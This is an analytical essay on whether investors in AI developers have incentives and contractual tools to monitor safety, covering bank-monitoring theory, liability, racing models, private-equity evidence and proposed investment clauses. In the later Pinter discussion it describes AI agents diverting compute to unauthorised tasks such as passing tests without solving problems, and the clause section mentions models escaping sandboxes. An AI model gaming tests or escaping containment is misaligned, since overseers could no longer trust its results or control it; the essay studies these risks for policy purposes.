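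Investing in many unrelated developers might not make a venture fund monitor them more diligently. Cerasi and Daltung (1995), in *The Optimal Size of a Bank*, found that diversification strengthens a bank owner's incentive to monitor if the bank is funded by borrowing, but not if it is funded by selling shares to outsiders. When a bank can't repay its debts in full, much of the gain from monitoring goes to its lenders. Diversification makes such shortfalls rarer, so the owner keeps more of the gain. An owner with outside shareholders keeps the same fraction of every gain, however many projects the bank funds. Pension schemes typically share in a venture fund's profits and losses and are not owed a fixed sum, so the fund is closer to a bank with outside shareholders.

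Cerasi and Daltung also point out that the people who do a bank's monitoring get overloaded. In their model, the cost of monitoring rises with the square of the total effort, so fully monitoring two projects costs one person four times as much as monitoring one, and monitoring three costs nine times as much. A bank can hire managers to share the work, but the owner then has to monitor the managers. A fund that wanted to watch five developers closely would face the same difficulty, particularly if few people had the expertise.

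### Checking cash and judging safety work

In Diamond's model, lenders need to know only how much cash the borrower has, and only after he has earned it. Economists often describe such problems with models of costly state verification, in which the borrower sees his return for free and anyone else must pay to check it. A debt contract reduces the number of checks because lenders inspect the borrower's accounts only if he pays less than the promised sum.

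Martinez-Miera's lecture slides, *Financial Intermediaries and Monitoring*, recast Diamond's theory with lenders who check a borrower only if he falls short. If a check costs φ and a shortfall has probability F, m separate lenders expect to spend a total of mφF, while a well-diversified bank expects to spend only φF, saving (m − 1)φF on each loan. Waiting for a shortfall is also cheaper than always checking. In Diamond's example, shops do badly a fifth of the time, so a $200 check would cost only $40 on average if the banker could wait. Diamond's main calculation assumes she can't, because she has to get to know a business in advance to make sense of its figures.

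An AI developer's safety work produces no signal like a missed payment to tell a monitor when to look, so she has to pay K every year, including all the years in which nothing would have gone wrong. Her task is also less definite than the banker's. The banker can open the shop's books and see whether it made $1 million or $1.4 million, but the monitor has to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was hard enough, and another competent person might disagree.

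Part of the theory still applies despite these differences. Martinez-Miera notes that delegation saves money wherever someone can pay to narrow a gap in information, whether by screening borrowers before a loan or by supervising them during it. This seems right for AI developers too, because one expert inspection costs less than a hundred, whatever the expert is looking for.

The threat that keeps the banker honest is harder to apply to a safety monitor. Diamond's depositors needn't know anything about shopkeeping, because a banker who doesn't monitor borrowers will sooner or later fail to pay his depositors. A pension scheme would get no such warning about a lazy safety monitor. Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a developer is careful, and even weaker evidence that the monitor had anything to do with it. The delegation cost is therefore probably much higher for safety work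 than for loans, because someone has to find another way to tell whether the monitor did her job.

### How large a reward the monitor needs

Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, assumed that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together, so the monitor can't rely on diversification. They called this unrealistic, but wanted to avoid the opposite extreme, in which a monitor with enough independent projects needs no money of her own. AI developers' successes and failures are probably partly correlated.

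In their model, an entrepreneur may run his project badly because he enjoys some private benefit from doing so. A monitor can spend an amount c to rule out the most tempting kind of misconduct, but nobody can verify that she spent it. Investors therefore give her a reward, R, that she receives only if the project succeeds. If the chance of success is p when she monitors and q when she doesn't, she will monitor only if

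pR − c ≥ qR, or equivalently R ≥ c/(p − q)

Suppose that monitoring a developer costs $10 million and raises the chance of a safe outcome from 97% to 99%. Monitoring then raises the monitor's expected reward by 2% of R, the reward for a safe outcome. That increase has to cover the $10 million, so R must be at least $500 million. The reward has to be larger when monitoring makes less difference. If monitoring raised the chance of a safe outcome by only 0.2 percentage points, R would have to be at least $5 billion.

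A $500 million reward that the monitor would collect 99% of the time far exceeds the $10 million her work costs. In Holmström and Tirole's model, competition takes away most of this surplus by making monitors invest in the projects they watch. A monitor who could earn 5% elsewhere would pay up to about $462 million for the right to this reward. Holmström and Tirole note that only the prospect of losing the $500 million gives her a reason to do the work, because her investment is already spent whether or not she does it.

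For a shareholder, R is the amount she would lose if the outcome were unsafe. A fund that owns 10% of a developer has $500 million at stake only if an accident would cost all the shareholders together $5 billion, which depends on how much of the harm they would bear. The fund that also owned a tenth of a rival would not monitor, because it had only $300 million at risk. Similarly, the $3 million of scrutiny that adds $20 million to a developer's value is worthwhile only for a fund that owns at least 15% of the developer.

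The person who decides whether to monitor also needs to share in the loss. Holmström and Tirole concede that their model fits owner-managers better than it fits most intermediaries, but they suggest that other managers may behave similarly if their benefits are proportional to the money they manage. A 1% fee gives a fund manager only a weak incentive to monitor. Monitoring that made a $500 million loss 2 percentage points less likely would be worth about $100,000 a year to her, but it would cost $10 million.

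Holmström and Tirole's monitor could be a bank that invests other people's deposits, or a venture capitalist whose own stake persuades less informed investors to invest alongside. Holmström and Tirole call the second arrangement certification. In theory the two work equally well, because other investors care only whether the monitor has enough to lose.

Some venture firms used to have a lot to lose in each company they backed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Accel Partners owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber at its listing. Partners from both firms sat on the companies' boards. AI developers have needed more money than many such firms could supply. Anthropic raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors before its listing, and OpenAI raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230. Some investors could still monitor on behalf of the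 others. Spark Capital, which led a funding round in Anthropic in 2023, has an investor on its board. Menlo Ventures controls a $750 million vehicle that pools many small investors' money into one holding in Anthropic. But Menlo has less to lose on money it manages for others than it would on the same amount of its own.

Holmström and Tirole's theory predicts that monitoring becomes less intensive when monitors' capital is scarce relative to that of the companies they watch. If this holds for AI, an investor shouldn't assume that someone is monitoring a developer just because famous venture firms own shares in it.

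### One monitor or several

A developer with hundreds of investors could have several monitors. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) examines what happens when two financiers watch the same company. The company's manager knows how much profit it has made and would like to keep some of it. Each financier can demand a payment from him and can spend money on lawyers and auditors to recover what he hides. The financiers share whatever they recover.

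If the financiers can see each other's efforts, they monitor more than a single merged financier would, because each bears only half of the joint cost of extra monitoring. If they can't, each relies on the other, and they stop monitoring altogether when profits are high and settle for a fixed payment. Khalil and colleagues found that in some cases two financiers monitor less than a single merged one would at almost every level of profit.

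Their conclusion that two financiers may monitor too much doesn't apply to safety. In their model, monitoring only decides who gets the profit, so its cost is a waste for society. But an inspection that prevents an accident creates value, and many of those who benefit have no say in how much monitoring takes place. The free riding in their model does apply to safety, because two investors may each skip examining a developer's sandbox in the belief that the other has done it.

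Evidence from lending suggests that investors deal with this problem by having the one who monitors hold a larger stake. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower, and a lead bank arranges the loan and usually does most of the monitoring. Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, found that when the borrower needs closer monitoring, the lead bank keeps a larger share of the loan and the group of lenders is more concentrated. This fits Holmström and Tirole's prediction, since the lead bank's incentive matters most when the borrower is hard to monitor. But the larger share reassures the other lenders only while the lead bank keeps it. A venture firm can sell its shares in a private developer to other investors, and can sell them more easily once the developer is listed.

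The main argument for using several monitors is that any one of them may lack the right expertise, become too friendly with the developer, or make an honest mistake. Suppose one monitor would find 60% of a developer's serious safety flaws. Two that worked equally hard and had unrelated blind spots would together find 84%, at twice the cost. But if each relied on the other to do the work and found only 30%, together they would find 51%, less than one diligent monitor would find alone. Two monitors that used the same tests might also find little more than one would.

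Several monitors are also harder to motivate than one. The second usually makes less difference because the first has already found the obvious flaws. If spending a second $10 million on monitoring raised the chance of a safe outcome by only half a percentage point, the second monitor would need a reward of $2 billion under Holmström and Tirole's condition.

These considerations favour making one named body responsible for the monitoring and penalising it if the work isn't done, so that nobody can shift the blame to someone else. However, that body shouldn't be the only one with access to the developer. A second team could repeat the monitor's work at random, say one year in ten. If the team could always tell when the monitor had done nothing, a $100 million penalty would remove the monitor's incentive to save $10 million by skipping the work. This is a fifth of the $500 million that the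 monitor would need to have at stake if investors could judge it only by results. The checks would cost about $1 million a year on average and might also catch some of the monitor's honest mistakes. They would fail if the second team were incompetent or depended on the monitor for its own work.

### Does monitoring by investors change anything?

All of these arguments assume that a company behaves differently when an investor watches it. This is hard to show, because venture investors may be good at choosing companies that would have succeeded anyway. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, used new airline routes to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of selection. When a new route shortens the journey between a venture firm and a company it has already funded, visits become easier but the choice of company stays the same. Almost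 90% of the 306 venture investors who answered their survey agreed that they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight.

The data cover 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead venture firms between 1977 and 2006. For 1,131 pairs of firm and company, a new route shortened the round trip by about two hours on average. Bernstein and colleagues compared these companies with others before and after the change. They found that the companies with shorter trips produced 3.1% more patents and received 5.8% more citations per patent. Their probability of going public rose by 1.0%, and their probability of any successful exit (a listing or a substantial sale) rose by 1.4%.

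A booming city might attract both new flights and inventive companies, so Bernstein and colleagues controlled for each year's conditions in the metropolitan areas at both ends of the route. The results also held when they used only routes that opened because of an airline merger or a new hub, which are unlikely to be related to any particular company. The effect came mainly from shorter journeys for lead investors, who do most of the monitoring, and much less from shorter journeys for their co-investors. This supports the view that monitoring works better when one investor takes charge of it.

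The study is good evidence that monitoring by investors changes companies' commercial results. It provides little evidence about safety, because Bernstein and colleagues measured patents and exits, which venture investors profit from, and did not measure accidents or harm to outsiders. The figures on patents and listings don't show whether a venture investor who visits a developer more often would be more likely to persuade it to test a model for another month or to release it a month early.

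## The monitor's stake: whose losses count

A venture investor who watches a developer closely will press for whatever raises the value of her shares. This arguably includes safety, because a serious failure would cost the developer money, the investor would bear part of that cost, she can see the danger coming, and closer monitoring makes it less likely. On this view, investors will monitor safety work to protect their own money, without being required to.

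Each step is true of some failures. Theft of a model's files, for example, costs the owners something. But the argument supports only as much monitoring as the investor's own losses justify, and the worst accidents could cause far larger losses for other people than for her.

### An accident bigger than the company

In an invented example, a developer worth $100 billion can spend $1 billion on a safety step, such as rebuilding its containment before a release. The step cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident by one percentage point. The accident would make the developer's shares worthless and do $1,000 billion of harm to others, half of it to other publicly traded companies.

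| | Loss in the accident | Expected gain from the step | Share of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's owners | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Holder of 5% of the developer alone | $5 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Holder of 5% of every listed company | $30 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Society | $1,100 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |

The owners are indifferent to taking a step whose benefit to society is eleven times its cost. If it cost slightly more, they would reject it, because it would lose them money.

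The investor who holds 5% has $5 billion to lose, ten times the stake a monitor needed in the earlier example based on Holmström and Tirole's condition. She may therefore have good reason to monitor, but she will demand the level of safety that suits the developer's shareholders.

The result depends on how much the developer is worth compared with the harm it could do. At Anthropic's valuation of around $1,500 billion, the same step would be worth $15 billion to the owners and $25 billion to society, so the owners would pay for it. A very valuable developer therefore has much more reason to be careful if an accident would destroy its value. But some accidents might not destroy it. If someone used a model to help build a weapon, investigators might never trace the help to the developer, or its customers might keep buying. If the shares would fall by only 5%, the step would be worth $0.75 billion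 to the owners, and they would again refuse it.

### Limited liability and the large upside

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to cover debts the company can't pay. If a court ordered the $100 billion developer to pay for $1,000 billion of harm, the victims could collect only what the company had left, which might be very little after such an accident.

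Stricter liability law would therefore give the owners no further reason to prevent this accident, since they already expect to lose everything in it. It would matter for smaller accidents. If one did $20 billion of harm to outsiders and left the business otherwise intact, the owners would bear that loss only if the company were liable. Liability gives investors a reason to care about accidents that the company could survive and pay for, but not about the part of the harm that exceeds the company's value.

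The owners keep all of the gains, however large. Suppose the developer could release a model three months early, which would raise both its chance of winning a $400 billion market and the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The owners would gain an expected $4 billion and lose an expected $1 billion, while everyone else would bear an expected loss of $10 billion. If a rival would otherwise have won the market, society might gain little from the change of winner. An investor who understood all this and cared only about her shares would vote for the early release.

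The temptation is greater for a developer in trouble. If the company were worth only $5 billion, the extra risk would cost its owners $50 million, and the prize would be the same. An investor can also escape the loss by selling before the accident. She has reason to care about later accidents only if the buyer can detect the risk and will pay less because of it.

### Owners of the whole market

A large pension or index fund can't escape the harm as easily, because it holds shares in most listed companies and so bears part of the harm that one of them does to the others. In the example, the fund with 5% of every listed company gains $0.3 billion from the safety step and bears $0.05 billion of the cost. It would still break even if the step reduced the risk by only a sixth of a percentage point, so the fund can support the step without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk.

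New York City's pension funds have $330 billion of investments, and had roughly $7 million at stake in Anthropic before it listed. An AI accident that took 1% off the value of their investments would cost them $3.3 billion, more than 400 times that stake.

This is the best case for expecting some investors to want more safety than a developer's other shareholders do. But even if diversified funds owned every share in the developer, they would pay at most $6 billion for the step, though it is worth $11 billion to society. They count harm to people, public services and unlisted businesses only if it also lowers share prices.

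The diversified fund may also be unable to get the step it wants. If the step cost $3 billion, the fund would still gain twice its share of the cost, but the developer's owners as a group would lose $2 billion. Founders, employees and venture investors with most of their wealth in the company would have reason to outvote the fund. The fund's manager, who earns only a small percentage fee, would gain very little from opposing them.

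Diversified funds may also want faster AI, because they share in other companies' gains from AI as well as their losses. If the safety step delayed a model that would have added $8 billion to the value of the other listed companies, the fund would lose $0.4 billion from the delay and gain only $0.3 billion from the lower risk.

### When customers pay for safety

Customers, like investors, might penalize a developer for its failures, in their case by paying more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider of a language model and several competing companies that use it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each company then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides whether to do further safety training, and competes for customers.

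Tsoy assumes that only the companies using the model bear the cost of accidents, for example when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it invests too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $50 million and would save each of ten companies $10 million. If the provider can capture 30% of the savings, it would earn only $30 million and would not make the improvement. The companies would together be willing to pay for it, but they can't make a joint offer because each bargains alone.

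The companies tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, as long as the companies are still doing some safety training, they do less of it when the provider does more, so the final product is no safer. Minimum standards can raise safety, but strict ones lower profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

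Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and makes assumptions that suit everyday errors that more training data can reduce. Customers notice these errors and lose money from them, but they have no similar reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

### Racing for a prize

Competition between developers can weaken the case for safety even when all of them would suffer from an accident. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab that arrives early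 has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard (total risk, which is close to a probability when it is small) from one more month of delay. A racing lab will accept the delay only if that fall is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. The first term contains N because each lab counts only part of the hazard its own speed adds, which is a third when there are three labs. The second term reflects each lab's incentive to win the prize. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the labs set one common speed to maximise their joint payoff, a fall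 of 0.25% would be enough, because one of them wins the prize at any speed.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50%. The calculation shows how much a common rule would change from that starting point. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and the gap would be 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan's common rule isn't the social optimum, because the labs' joint payoff leaves out harm to outsiders and benefits to consumers.

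Gan's model has no investors, but it implies what two kinds of owner would want. Someone who owns shares in only one lab would want it to race. Someone with equal stakes in all three would prefer the common rule, since she owns part of whichever lab wins. Many investors have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but few have much control, and an agreement between rivals to slow down could raise questions under competition law.

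Persuading a single developer to be careful reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab adopted the coordinated speed, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would respond by raising their capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 53.6%, a smaller drop than if the labs had not responded.

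### Foreseeing a risk and reducing it

An investor acting on such figures would have to choose among very different estimates. Besides the 75%, Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The figures are even harder to use because they describe different events over different periods. The owners in the example of the $100 billion developer would change their decision if their estimate of the step's effect moved from 1.1 percentage points to 0.9, and no one can measure the risk of a catastrophe that precisely.

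Even perfect foresight might not lead investors to limit the risks of AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which companies hand computing power to AI agents. An agent may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. As agents across the economy divert more, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Investors in the model know this, so they pay less for AI capacity. But each is too small to affect the risk and takes it as given, so together they can install too much capacity.

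Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, though the paper gives his own views. He finds that verification improves AI agents' work less when every company pays for it than when only one does. In his model, companies can pay for verification such as hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake results. If one company does this, its agent does more useful work. If all of them do, production grows, and they bid up wages as they compete for the same workers. Higher wages reduce the profit from useful AI work. The agents value that profit, so they have less reason to do the work, and this offsets part of the improvement.

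If there were no risk of a common loss, companies would buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would raise welfare. When the risk exists, extra verification also makes the loss less likely, a benefit that no single company counts, so the total effect on welfare could be positive or negative. However, Pinter finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, because agents divert less while useful output stays about the same.

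The wage effect comes from a model with a fixed workforce, and Pinter uses "verification" to mean companies checking their AI agents, whereas an investor would be checking a developer. The finding therefore doesn't show that investors should inspect less. It does suggest that a monitor should ask what else the developer is spending money on, because a developer that doubles its safety budget while building ten times as much computing capacity may not have become safer.

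Pinter asked four language models for plausible values to use in his own model, and their central answers implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. He presents the exercise as exploratory, and the answers are no substitute for evidence on what AI agents do.

### A race between volunteers

All three models assume that people respond sensibly to the losses from failure, but an experiment raises some doubt about this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

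The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

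A maximum of 90% rather than 60% should have made Unsafe much less attractive. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each if the maximum was 60%, but only about 7 if it was 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often in the 90% group. They found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

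Among the 338 players in the main analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and the type of regression they had planned in advance gave a weaker association. The evidence for an effect of "falling behind", a phrase from the paper's title, is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often in one version of the analysis, and only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In a simpler version, the relationship was reversed. The group with the 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper's regression table and a figure caption report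 opposite directions for the difference.

Volunteers playing for points may not behave like a board that could lose its company, and the game did not include harm to bystanders. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a larger private loss will reliably make competitors more careful. An investor's threat to punish a developer for taking risks might have little effect if the developer's managers were mainly focused on their rivals.

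### Injuries, deaths and pollution under new owners

Most of the evidence on how owners behave in other industries concerns private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Such a firm has a large stake and full control, so it is much closer to Alchian and Demsetz's monitor than a fund with a 10% stake in an AI developer is.

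Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched 13,452 American workplaces to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared injuries in the four years before and after each purchase with those at similar workplaces in the same industry. The annual number of injuries per employee fell by 0.74 to 1.00 percentage points, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the average before the purchase.

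Safety inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, which suggests that the new owners were not simply reporting fewer injuries. The owners seem to have benefited too, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored more closely at every level. But the improvement was not linked to visible changes on the board, and it was smaller in companies with more debt.

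In nursing homes, the same kind of owner had the opposite effect. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used records of patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, and found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. This estimate corrects for the lower-risk patients that these homes attracted, who could have made their care look better than it was. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase in mortality at 10%, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

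The most likely reason for the difference is who pays for the harm. When a worker is injured, her employer faces fines and lost work. A nursing home may lose little when its care gets worse, because the government pays much of the bill and patients can't easily compare homes. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, similarly said in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that the homes have little financial incentive to improve care or even to keep patients alive.

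Factories and nursing homes differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the reason by itself. Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, provides a better test by looking within one industry, energy. Companies polluted less under private equity when they faced a high risk of paying for pollution. When a rule change lowered that risk for projects on federal land, companies with private equity owners polluted more. An earlier abstract of the study reported that these owners cut the use of toxic chemicals by 70% on average, a figure that doesn't show the increase in pollution where liability was low. In a 2020 version, Bellon found that owners increased pollution after the risk fell only if they were far from selling, perhaps because those closer to a sale expected buyers to object.

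Liability can also work through financiers. Bellon, in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied a 1996 American law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up polluted property that borrowers had pledged as security. Borrowers whose lenders benefited from the law polluted more and cut their investment in pollution-control technology by 14.7%. This is the closest evidence on AI investors, since it shows companies behaving differently when their financiers' stake in the harm changes. A law that made a developer's investors pay for some external harm might have a similar effect. But a poorly designed test for dangerous abilities may not leave the kind of traces pollution does, which inspectors can measure and courts can put a monetary value on.

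Cohn and colleagues suggest another explanation for their results. Leaving the stock market may have let managers invest in safety that would pay off only later. Injuries fell more in companies that had shown signs of pressure for quick profits, and a 2018 draft found no fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. Cohn and colleagues call this evidence speculative. If the explanation is right, joining the stock market could make such investment harder, which is relevant now that Anthropic is a listed company.

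### What prices can reveal

Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) discusses two events from that year: the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, and a US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its flagship model, Fable 5, within days of launch. According to Sustainalytics, a swing in valuation followed the withdrawal. This suggests that investors respond when a safety dispute threatens sales. The swing is weaker evidence that they respond to danger, because a government order costs the company revenue whether or not the model was unsafe.

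The incidents did not stop investors from providing money. Anthropic still found buyers for its shares in November, although New York City's comptroller had asked it to deal with its safety and security problems first. The price doesn't show whether investors care about safety, because several explanations fit it. Investors may have judged the problems minor or fixable, or taken them seriously but expected growth to outweigh them. The most worried investors may also have stayed away, leaving the more confident ones to set the price.

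The effect of a change in risk on the share price could also be too small to notice. If investors raised their estimate of a company's chance of becoming worthless in the coming year from 1% to 2%, they should pay about 1% less for its shares. News about revenue or interest rates can move a share price by more than that. Private financing rounds are even less informative, because they set a price only occasionally and an investor may accept a high price in return for inspection rights or a board seat that outsiders never hear about.

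Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so researchers will be able to compare how they move after an incident with how the wider market moves. That would be better evidence, but it would measure only what shareholders expect to lose. If the $100 billion developer became one percentage point more likely to have its accident, the total value of its shares should fall by $1 billion, and it would fall by the same amount if the accident threatened nobody else.

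## What investors can see and what they can do

Investors who can't judge a developer's safety work from its share price have to use rights that they have by law or have bargained for. Information rights let them read a report or question a manager, and control rights let them block a decision or remove a director. A fund would need both kinds to discover that a test was too easy and then delay the release.

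### The instruments

| Instrument | What it could reveal or change about safety | Who has it in a private developer | Who has it in a listed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information rights: a contract entitles the investor to regular reports | Usually only accounts and budgets, but the contract could add test results | Large investors who asked for them | Usually nobody, because these rights normally end at the listing |
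| Inspection of books: a legal right to read company records for a proper purpose | Minutes and board papers that mention safety | Any shareholder who hasn't waived it | Any shareholder |
| Board seat | Confidential papers, a chance to question managers, and one vote on the board | Some lead investors | Whoever wins the election |
| Observer seat: a place at board meetings without a vote | Most of what a director hears | Some large investors | Rarely anyone |
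| Covenants: promises with a penalty for breaking them | Whatever the promise covers | Lenders and some investors | Mostly lenders |
| Payment in stages | The developer gets the money only if it meets a milestone | Large investors and suppliers | The same, if they have promised future funding |
| Votes | Who sits on the board, and advice to managers through shareholder proposals | Holders of voting shares | Holders of voting shares |
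| Sale of the stake | Nothing directly, though heavy selling makes new money more expensive to raise | Investors who get the company's consent | Any shareholder |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Since 2025 this has mostly meant formal documents, such as minutes, annual accounts and papers that went to the board. A shareholder might eventually read about a sandbox failure that the head of testing reported to the board, but probably not one recorded only in an engineer's log.

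A director sees much more, but she owes her duties to the company and may not be free to pass on what she learns. The fund that nominated her might hear some of it, but the 100 pension schemes invested in the fund would probably hear nothing.

An investor in a listed company may also have to choose between receiving confidential safety information and remaining free to sell its shares. American securities law generally bars investors from trading on important information they received in confidence. A fund whose experts found a serious containment flaw in a confidential review could not then sell its shares. An index fund would give up little by accepting such information, because it can't sell a careless developer's shares anyway, but it may have no staff who could understand it.

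### Milestones that reward revenue

Paying in stages gives an investor more influence than a small block of votes, because she can withhold her money without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's largest backers already pay this way. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. According to the exhibits, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends on computing capacity.

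Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts, including the revenue targets. A safety condition could be among the hidden terms, but only if Anthropic considered it immaterial, since the rules don't allow a company to withhold anything material. The visible terms could work against safety, because a developer that must reach a sales figure by December to collect its next payment has a reason not to hold back a model in November.

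One of the contracts has a term that lenders could adapt for a safety covenant. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the higher rate adds about $43 million of interest in the first year. A lender could similarly charge a developer more interest while the developer was behind on its safety tests. The lender would be more likely to carry out this threat than a threat to demand all its money back, which might ruin the company and leave the loan unpaid.

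### Four clauses the fund could ask for

The fund that owns a tenth of a developer could ask for these clauses when it invests:

1. **Access.** "Twice a year, two experts whom the fund chooses may read the company's test results, sandbox settings and alarm logs, and may question any member of the safety staff without a manager present."
2. **Notice.** "The company will tell the fund within three days if a model reaches a computer outside its sandbox, if anyone copies a model's files without permission, or if managers waive a safety rule."
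3. **Payment in stages.** "The fund will pay $2 billion in four equal parts. It owes each part only after an assessor whom both sides accept confirms that the company ran its published tests on every model it released since the last payment."
4. **Halting.** "If the company rates a model at its highest risk level, it will not release the model or use it internally until the director whom the fund nominated agrees in writing."

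A court could easily apply the first clause if the company locked the experts out, but it would be much harder to tell whether the company had shown them everything. The experts would need enough access to notice a gap, for example by comparing the list of models in use with the list of models the safety team had tested.

The notice clause names events that either happened or didn't. But the company can only report an escape that it has noticed, and the fund may never learn if the company stays quiet. Managers could also avoid having to report a waiver by rewriting the rule first, so the clause should refer to the safety policy as it stood on a fixed date.

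Damages are a poor remedy for a breach of either clause. Courts normally compensate the fund for its own loss, and if no accident followed the breach, the fund might not be able to prove any. If an accident did follow, the fund could claim for the fall in the value of its shares but not for the harm to other people. The contract could set a fixed sum for each breach, but American courts won't enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. The fund would do better to ask for a court order requiring the company to open its records, and to have the company agree in advance that such an order is appropriate.

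The fund can enforce the third clause itself by withholding its money. The penalty to the developer is only the extra cost of replacing that money. If other investors would provide the missing $500 million on terms that cost the developer 2% more, the penalty is $10 million. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), or about $3.9 billion a month. If waiting for the tests cost a company of that size 1% of a month's revenue, or $39 million, it would rather lose the instalment. The clause also gives the developer a reason to publish easier tests.

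A fund has more bargaining power over a developer that is short of money. In early December 2026, OpenAI had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors, according to reports summarised in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). An investor who offered the remaining $9 billion could ask for a lot. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it needed no particular investor. But a developer that is short of money also has more reason to release early, so it is more tempted to break the conditions investors impose.

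The halting clause is lawful in principle. Delaware amended its law in 2024 to let companies grant shareholders vetoes by contract, after a court had ruled against one such agreement. But the clause takes effect only if the company rates its own model at the highest level, and managers who want a release can rate the model lower. A fund with a veto over releases may also owe duties to the other shareholders, who could sue it for using the veto, and many funds would not want that risk.

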